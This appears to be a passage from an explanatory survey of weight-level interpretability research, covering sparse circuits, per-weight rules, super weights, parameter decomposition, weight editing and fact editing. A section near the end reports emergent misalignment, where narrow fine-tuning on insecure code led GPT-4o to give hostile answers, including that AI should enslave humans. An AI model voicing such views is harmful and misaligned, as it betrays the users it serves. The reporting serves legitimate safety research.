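Sparse models also need much more computation than dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much, both to train and to run. Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team has had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best opaque ones.

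They therefore also tried using a sparse network to study a dense one. They trained the sparse network together with components that translate between the two networks' internal numbers at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output a single mark after a double one. They describe these results as preliminary.

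### Circuits that pruning creates

A circuit that performs a task on its own may still work differently from the network it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse transformers on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits. He then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a clause containing a woman's name, such as "when rita went to the woods", and "is" after one containing a man's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the network to have learned this task. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

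Pruning can produce a circuit that behaves differently from the full network, because it can remove nodes that cancel out the effects of others. Suppose three nodes add 4, −3 and −1 to a word's score, so that together they have no effect on it. If pruning removes the last two, the remaining node strongly favours a word that the full network does not. That node and its weights are part of the full network, but the circuit favours the word only because the other two nodes were deleted.

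Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. One responded to men's names in the original network and to women's names in the pruned one. In another task, the network had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". It could do this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, and these methods disagree only when both people have the same gender. The original network was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must usually have matched the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times on sentences with one man and one woman, and 77 of the resulting circuits performed well enough to keep. Many of these got almost every same-gender sentence wrong because they chose the opposite gender to the second name.

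These results don't show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, and he later thought that averages might have been more faithful. He also writes that his results count against the pruning algorithm but have little bearing on sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method of removal was an imperfect test, and the bracket circuit is also supported by the mistakes it predicted in the whole network.

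A commenter on the post reported similar problems with circuits found by splitting a network's weights into learned parts. The commenter suggested having an adversary try to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to remove. A circuit that works only when a convenient set of nodes is removed would fail this test. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break genuine circuits by exploiting random noise.

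### A rule for when a weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from an otherwise complete network, so their test can't produce the cancelling combinations that worried Drori. They asked whether one short description could cover all the text on which a weight matters, not just the text in one task.

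The experiments compared two sparse transformers with two dense ones. The sparse models were Gao and colleagues' Python model, in which about 99% of the weights are zero, and one of Drori's story models, in which about 98% are zero. The dense models were a dense version of Drori's model and Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose language model. The weights tested were a random sample of each model's nonzero weights, excluding those in the attention heads.

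For each weight, they ran the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and compared the predictions at every token. They collected the tokens with the largest differences, which together made up 90% of the total difference, along with eight tokens of context on each side. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, generated 100 candidate rules from these passages for when the weight mattered. Each rule was a short Python function that returns true or false for any token.

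To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the model's loss with the weight active everywhere, L(all), nowhere, L(none), only where the rule holds, L(rule), and only where it doesn't, L(other). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. From these they calculated

recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L(all)) / (L(none) − L(all)),

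inverse = 1 − (L(other) − L(all)) / (L(none) − L(all)).

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is active only where the rule holds. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is active everywhere else. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and the rule passes if its score is at least 0.75.

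The rule for one weight in the Python model was that the current token is "import" or "from", words that Python programs use to load other code. Removing the weight changed the loss by 0.00042, and the rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The table combines these figures with the model's usual loss of 2.34 and adds an invented rule that covers only "import".

| | "import" or "from" | "import" only (invented) |
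|---|---|---|
| L(all) | 2.34000 | 2.34000 |
| L(none) | 2.34042 | 2.34042 |
| L(rule) | 2.34000 | 2.34012 |
| L(other) | 2.34042 | 2.34030 |
| Recovery | 1 | 0.71 |
| Inverse | 0 | 0.29 |
| Score | 1 (passes) | 0.71 (fails) |

The change in loss looks tiny because it is averaged over all tokens. If one token in a hundred were "import" or "from", the loss at those tokens would rise by 0.042, so the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 4%.

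In both columns, recovery and inverse add up to 1. This happens whenever removing the weight at one token affects only the prediction made there. The sum is also close to 1 in several published examples, such as a weight in Pythia-70m with a recovery of 0.79 and an inverse of 0.19, so the inverse often adds little information. It also can't exclude a useless rule that is true of every token, which would have a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. To exclude such rules, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any that holds for more than half of all tokens, and a rule that held for a random half would score only about 0.5.

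They also tested the rules on new text. They wrote and chose each rule using one portion of text, tested it once on a second, and used ten more for the strictest test. To pass that test, a weight's average score over the ten portions had to reach 0.75 and be clearly higher than an uninterpretable weight would get by chance.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new portion | Pass the strictest test |
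|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the share of interpretable weights in the sparse models at 12 to 31%. They don't explain where this range comes from, and it doesn't match any column of the table. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for one new portion of text, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The pass rates on the strictest test are lower but less likely to include weights that passed by luck. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights, those whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001, passed this test.

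The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding rules for more weights. The order of the four networks stayed the same, so the gap between sparse and dense networks is more dependable than the percentages, which reflect the language model's skill as well as the readability of the weights.

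Part of that gap may be due to the small size of the effects. In the sample from Pythia-70m, removing any single weight changed the loss by less than 0.0001, and random noise can hide an effect that small. A weight that fails the test may have a role that is too slight to measure alone, or one that a short rule can't express. For instance, one weight in the Python model stops it from closing a quotation too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a quotation. A rule that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as lower bounds on what the method could find.

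Some weights were more specific than the units they belong to. One unit in the Python model responds to numbers in general and has nine nonzero incoming weights, whose rules distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other categories. In Drori's sparse model, a unit that responds to speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered" also has weights that lower its response to "thought" and "believed". Someone who looked only at when the unit was active would miss the effect of these weights.

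Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. From the rule for the "import" weight, a reader can tell where removing the weight will change predictions, but not which next tokens would become more or less likely, or what doubling the weight would do. A doctor who reads θ = 38.0 in the fever test can work out how any new cut-off would change the results. So even a weight that passes the strictest test is less readable than θ.

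They also count the zeros as explained, since zeros need no explanation, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of a network's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have rules, then 99.15% of the weights count as explained, even though 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule.

### Weights that can break a model

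Most single weights do very little on their own. In 2024, however, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing one weight can ruin a large language model. They named such parameters super weights. Apple's *The Super Weight* explains that altering a very small number of them can destroy a model's ability to write coherent text.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. The loss rose by about 8.4, or 20,000 times the effect of the "import" weight, although the models and texts differ. On science questions with four possible answers, the smaller OLMo-1B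 fell from 61% to 27%, where guessing would score 25%. OLMo-7B fell only from 73% to 61%, since a model that can no longer write may still rank four given answers sensibly.

Size alone is not enough to identify a super weight. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but these models may have super weights that a search by size would miss.

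They also tested whether important weights are useful to adjust. They trained only the 100 largest weights in OLMo-1B on the science questions and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy fell to 25%, and training as many as 8,192 of the largest weights didn't help. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the largest weights, accuracy rose to 64%. Because they chose the largest weights, the experiment partly tests large weights in general, not only super weights. Still, it shows that an important weight isn't necessarily a useful one to adjust. Researchers know where the super weights are and what removing them does, but they can't use them to adjust a model's answers as a doctor would use a cut-off.

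### Giving a language model the weights as text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim gave their language models text on which a weight mattered. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read weights directly. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, they found that it could name the game a small network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised a language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights, but it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

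Ahmed suspected that a language model might recognise a familiar kind of network and guess the rest. He tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. The prompt contained the formula for each layer and every weight to three decimal places, but no names for the classes. Opus 5.5 could not run code or use the network.

It did some calculations well. For networks that Ahmed had stopped after three training steps, it worked out the number of steps from stored averages close to 0.729. These averages start at 1, and the usual software multiplies the old value by 0.9 at each step, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three steps. It also correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. It noticed that the final weights separated the vehicle outputs from the animal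 outputs.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network, which doesn't change how it processes an image. Opus 5.5 still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it named them by the standard class order. It misidentified all nine pairs of outputs it interpreted, for example taking "automobile" and "truck" for "deer" and "horse". In another session, with the original order, it had accurately described the limits of its method: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

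Opus 5.5 also relied on familiar examples when the images were less well known. It mistook all three networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Poché and colleagues found that language models relied on general knowledge in a similar way. People can make the same mistake with a single parameter. Someone who saw the rule x ≥ 38 without labels might guess that it tested for fever, when it sorted shoes by size.

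The experiment is small, and Ahmed ran most of the tests only once. He did not test GPT-6 Astra or ask Opus 5.5 to calculate a network's output for a particular image. He concludes that Opus 5.5 did not trace how the networks worked, partly because it said it had examined the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. He concedes that following 125,000 weights in a single reply without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

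Training and tools may help language models read weights. *Weight Oracles*, a 2026 paper that Ahmed cites, trained language models to do this and let them pass some of the calculations to a program. The models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on new examples. But anyone who has a network's weights can already get its outputs by running it, so people don't learn what the weights stand for from accurate simulation alone.

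## Splitting a network's parameters into parts and editing them

A single weight may be too small a unit to read. The weights of a linear digit classifier make sense only when arranged as a picture, and the weights in a deep network may likewise belong to patterns that span thousands of them. Parameter decomposition methods rewrite a trained network's weights as a sum of such patterns, without changing the network. People may be able to read these patterns, and perhaps predict the effect of changing one.

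### A worked example

Suppose one layer of a diagnostic network receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂. They are (1, 1) for a patient with a rash, (1, −1) for one with a stiff neck, and (2, 0) for one with both. The layer multiplies them by a 2×2 matrix of weights, W, to get a score for measles and a score for meningitis. The table shows W and two pieces that add up to it.

| Weight | W | Rash piece | Stiff-neck piece |
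|---|---|---|---|
| From h₁ to measles | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| From h₂ to measles | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| From h₁ to meningitis | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| From h₂ to meningitis | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The −1 suggests that a high h₂ counts against meningitis, but this means little to a doctor because h₂ isn't a medical quantity. The pieces are easier to read. Each is a rank-one matrix, so all its numbers come from multiplying each entry of one short list, U, by each entry of another, V. V is the piece's reading direction, the combination of inputs it responds to, and U is its writing direction, the amounts it adds to the outputs.

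For the rash piece, V is (½, ½) and U is (3, 1). The piece calculates ½h₁ + ½h₂, which is 1 for a rash and 0 for a stiff neck, then adds 3 times this value to the measles score and 1 times it to the meningitis score. For the stiff-neck piece, V is (½, −½) and U is (−1, 3), so a stiff neck lowers the measles score by 1 and raises the meningitis score by 3. In symbols, W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ. For a larger matrix, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, where c numbers the pieces.

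W could also be split into one piece with the two weights from h₁ and another with the two weights from h₂. But scoring a patient with only a rash would then require both pieces. Without the h₂ piece, the scores would be 1 for measles and 2 for meningitis instead of 3 and 1. In the original split, scoring the same patient requires only the rash piece, because the stiff-neck piece adds zero. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces.

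The split also makes W easier to edit. If a doctor wants a stiff neck to add 5 to the meningitis score, she can change the stiff-neck piece's U from (−1, 3) to (−1, 5). This changes the two meningitis weights in W from 2 and −1 to 3 and −2, and the scores for a rash stay the same. If she instead changed only the −1 in W to −2, a stiff neck would add 4, and a rash would no longer raise the meningitis score.

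### Testing which pieces are unnecessary

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents a version of the method developed by a team led by researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. The team wants the pieces to add up to the original weights, each piece to be simple, and each input to need as few pieces as possible. Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, should also leave the output unchanged.

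The combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose someone adds two more pieces to the diagnostic layer and, for a rash, one raises the measles score by 5 and the other lowers it by 5. All the pieces still add up to W, and removing both new ones changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would miss the problem. But removing just one would change the measles score for a rash from 3 to 8 or −2. Drori's pruned circuits failed for a similar reason.

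A decomposition could also have a separate piece for every training text, each built to give the right output for that text alone. This would reproduce the network's behaviour on those texts by memorisation, without revealing anything about how the network works. The rule about combinations prevents this because it requires the output for one text to stay the same when pieces for other texts are present.

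*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces how researchers developed the method. The attribution-based version of January 2025 split toy networks into parts that were each as large as the whole network. The stochastic version of June 2025 used rank-one parts, so a part of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A second network learned to estimate which parts were needed for each input, and the researchers checked its estimates by removing random amounts of the others.

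Random removal can easily miss a harmful combination, since 10,000 unnecessary pieces can be present or absent in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. Goodfire's adversarial version, published in May 2026, also searches for the worst case. At each stage of training, it repeatedly adjusts how much of each unnecessary piece to remove, to change the network's output as much as possible. Training then alters the pieces and the importance estimates so that these removals change the output less.

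### Pieces of a small language model

The Goodfire team applied this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed the 28 million parameters in its 24 main weight matrices and left out the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, the network needed 205 of these pieces for each token.

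The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces present, compared with 2.71 for the original network. Keeping only the pieces that the method identified as necessary for each token raised it to 2.94. The original network had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the supposedly unnecessary pieces must contribute something.

The decomposition also holds up only against a limited adversary. The team measured the damage by KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities and is zero if they match. The divergence from the original network's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40 after 320 steps, which means the predictions then had almost nothing in common. The team thinks better training could make the decomposition more robust, but doesn't know how much robustness to require.

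They compared the pieces with transcoders, wide layers trained separately to imitate a network's own layers using only a few active units at a time. When each method used its standard training, the parameter pieces reproduced the network's predictions better for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders, like the pieces, were trained to match the network's final output. The best transcoder then increased the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces.

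But these transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. Some were trained to imitate each layer using the original network's exact internal numbers. When they instead received slightly wrong numbers from earlier transcoders, the increase in loss rose to about 3. The parameter pieces did about equally well under both conditions, probably because their training had included many partial removals. Unlike the transcoders, they are also parts of the original matrices.

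The team measured readability with an intruder test, in which a language model had to pick out the one passage where a piece didn't matter from several where it did. The parameter pieces scored about as well as transcoders with standard training, provided the team ignored passages where a piece had an estimated importance below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One piece matters on the word "it", another on "and", "or" and "but", and another on words about time, such as "December" and "2002". The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short labels for the pieces, but the team found that some labels missed what a piece did. Some pieces also have several roles. For example, one responds to both women's names and scientific writing.

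The team then studied how pieces work together to predict the word after "The princess lost". The full network gives "her" a probability of 0.59, and six pieces on their own raise this to 0.90. Some of the six carry information about the princess's gender forward to the next word, while others respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. However, when an adversary chose how much of every other piece to include, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under a stricter procedure that allowed for such an adversary, the team had to keep 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.44.

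The story about the princess is therefore easy to understand but leaves out most of the computation. Even the larger diagram shows only how strongly the pieces influence one another in this sentence, and a person can't calculate the output from it. But it does support some predictions. For example, if one of the pieces that carry the gender information is removed from the full network, the network's first choice changes from "her" to "his".

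The decomposition also depends on the random numbers with which training starts. The team ran the method twice and matched each piece with the most similar one from the other run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports average similarities of 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained pieces and 0.81 for transcoders with standard training. The team suggests that a network may have many equally good decompositions, in which case the pieces would have the same identifiability problem as the network's weights.

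### Rewriting a piece

A doctor who raises θ in the fever test can predict which patients' results will change. Editing a network tests whether its pieces have similarly predictable effects. In the third of the transformer's four layers, the Goodfire team found six pieces that matter almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They pointed the writing direction of one of these pieces towards the letter "o" to make the network complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

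As intended, the edit made the network much more likely to write "o" after the start of an emoticon, but it also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, the team used LoRA, a common method for changing a network with little compute, to train two small adjustments to the same matrix. Both were trained to produce "o" in the right places and leave nearby predictions unchanged.

| Adjustment | Side effects within 20 tokens | Side effects elsewhere |
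|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Larger than the hand edit's |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Smaller than the hand edit's | Smaller than the hand edit's |

So a person who could read the piece did worse than an automatic method, LoRA, with enough examples. The comparison is slightly generous to LoRA, because the team used the emoticon piece to find its training examples. But they also admit to cherry-picking the task because the network had pieces devoted to it. They tried only the simplest kind of edit, and suspect that some side effects arose because they hadn't allowed for how the last layer would process the altered numbers.

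Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit using a version of the method that needs less computation because it decomposes only the parts of a network that matter for chosen inputs. All the remaining weights go into one large leftover piece. To keep the decomposed parts from disturbing anything else, training also includes ordinary text, on which the leftover piece is always present.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied the method to a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting the token tables. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the network had learned both abbreviations. The method found 248 pieces that mattered for the two phrases, some for only one of them. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of these pieces and swapped the writing directions within each pair, adjusting their strengths. As they had predicted, the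 network then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

On most other text the predictions barely changed, even where the original network expected "np" or "pd" for another reason. Training had not rewarded the pieces for working after a swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. The result is good evidence that the pieces carry the associations they seem to. But the network had memorised two short, fixed phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect editing general knowledge to be harder.

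They also extracted the pieces that the four-layer Goodfire network uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A network made only of these pieces still predicted CSS fairly well, but often repeated "the" when given English. One piece mattered for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing all 1,638 pieces would affect more than the network's knowledge of CSS, because many of them also matter for other text.

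### Independent tests on larger models

Lee Sharkey worked on both the Goodfire decomposition and the targeted version, so these results don't come from independent groups. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested Goodfire's method on larger networks and compared it with their own method. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models. The largest model, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters.

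Their intruder test used five passages, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. To test editing, they removed the pieces that seemed to have the greatest effect on a chosen feature of the network's internal activity. They then measured how concentrated the change was on that feature, compared with removing the same number of random pieces. The result is a ratio, where 1 means that removing the chosen pieces was no better than removing random ones.

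| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, Goodfire's method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder found, rival method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Edit ratio, Goodfire's method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edit ratio, rival method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the pieces from Goodfire's method were no more readable than chance, and editing them worked no better than editing at random. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the method's training signal, which comes mainly from the network's final output and has to pass back through many layers in a deep network. The rival method uses the output of the matrix itself. Adding this second signal to Goodfire's method improved its intruder scores, but only to 25% and 24% on the larger models.

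These results are a serious warning about scaling up, though people often tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas the Goodfire team decomposed all of them together. The rival method also has looser requirements for its pieces. Each piece is linked to a feature of the network's activity, and the active pieces must reproduce the matrix's output on real text, but the pieces don't have to add up to the original weights or withstand removal in any combination. They may be easier to read partly because they are less faithful to the network.

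The rival method's edits are also imprecise. On Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features did, apparently added together. This is much better than random removal, but it is too imprecise for a doctor who wants to adjust one diagnosis.

Another approach uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard mathematical method, to split matrices into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another. SVD alone doesn't guarantee that the pieces are readable. In the diagnostic example, the split by findings and the split by inputs are both valid SVDs of W, so the method may not return the one a doctor can read. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut each matrix into blocks of columns and apply SVD to each block.

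Manvi and Tajreen did this for all seven types of matrix in the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and report that all 182 matrices passed their tests. In one first-layer matrix, a typical writing direction captured 12.6 percentage points more of the matrix's output than a random direction did, compared with 1.2 points when they applied SVD to the whole matrix. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because they tried several block sizes and kept the best passing result. Two types of matrix also failed in their raw form, so they split adjusted versions instead.

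Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that people can read their pieces, but they did test whether the pieces' effects are predictable. They pushed the network's internal numbers along a piece's writing direction and checked whether the scores for the next word changed as the final table of weights implied. For one type of matrix, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was about 0.91 in the last layer but close to zero in the first six. A writing direction therefore predicts the output well when no further layers follow, but very poorly when twenty do. This may help explain the emoticon edit's side effects.

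### Finding a fact and changing it

Before parameter decomposition, researchers tried to edit language models by finding the layer where a fact is stored. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding it. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and scrambled its internal representation of "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original numbers one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers had the greatest effect, and a rank-one change to a matrix in one of them could make the model answer "Rome".

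Later work cast doubt on whether this was a case of understanding a network well enough to edit it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where an edit worked best. The choice of layer greatly affected how well an edit worked, but some layers were good places to edit whether or not tracing had located the fact there.

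The two findings are compatible because a later layer can override information that an earlier layer supplied, so an edit can succeed in a layer other than the one that tracing identifies. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found where the network stores a fact. They also need to predict the edit's side effects, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did when they swapped "np" and "pd" and checked the rest of the text.

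Later results are more encouraging but do not overturn the earlier ones. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues showed that editing methods often change a fact but not its consequences. For example, a model edited to record a company's move from Paris to Rome may still output that its head office is in France. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues reported better results when they first identified the parts of a model that look up a fact and edited only those. These edits held up better when questions were rephrased, and were harder to undo by retraining, than edits guided by tracing from the output. Locating a fact before editing it can therefore help, but whether it does depends on how researchers define where the fact is stored.

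### Narrow training with broad effects

Most people who change a language model's weights do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of what they want, rather than by editing the weights by hand. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Yet on a selected set of eight open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

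They also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly hostile. So knowing exactly what code a model would learn to write would not have been enough to predict the effect on its other answers.

Small changes to the weights can have the same result. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters by training a single rank-one change on narrow sets of harmful advice. Like the emoticon edit, this change consists of one reading direction and one writing direction. A rank-one change is easy to write down, but it affects every text in which the network's internal numbers have a component along the reading direction. The emoticon piece mattered almost only at the start of emoticons,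 but a change trained only on harmful advice has no such restriction unless someone adds one.

These experiments show that a change can have broad effects even if its purpose is narrow or it involves few numbers. They don't show that nobody could have predicted the effects by reading the weights, because nobody had tried. Researchers at OpenAI later found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that was associated with morally dubious characters and became more active after this kind of training. That helped explain the behaviour and offered a way to detect it, but they found the direction by studying the model's activity on text after the training, not by reading the changed weights.

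### The distance to models in use

Qwen-3-8B appears to be the largest model in which researchers have split weights into pieces and reported readable meanings for them. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one of its matrices, with about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. They also decomposed all 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, into 442,368 pieces and examined a small number of them in detail. The four-layer transformer is the largest model that Goodfire's adversarial method has fully decomposed.

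AI companies don't usually publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small and 36,000 times as many as the Goodfire team decomposed. If the number of pieces grew in proportion, a decomposition of Kimi K2 like Goodfire's would have about 360 million pieces. Looking at each piece for ten seconds, without breaks, would take a person more than a century.
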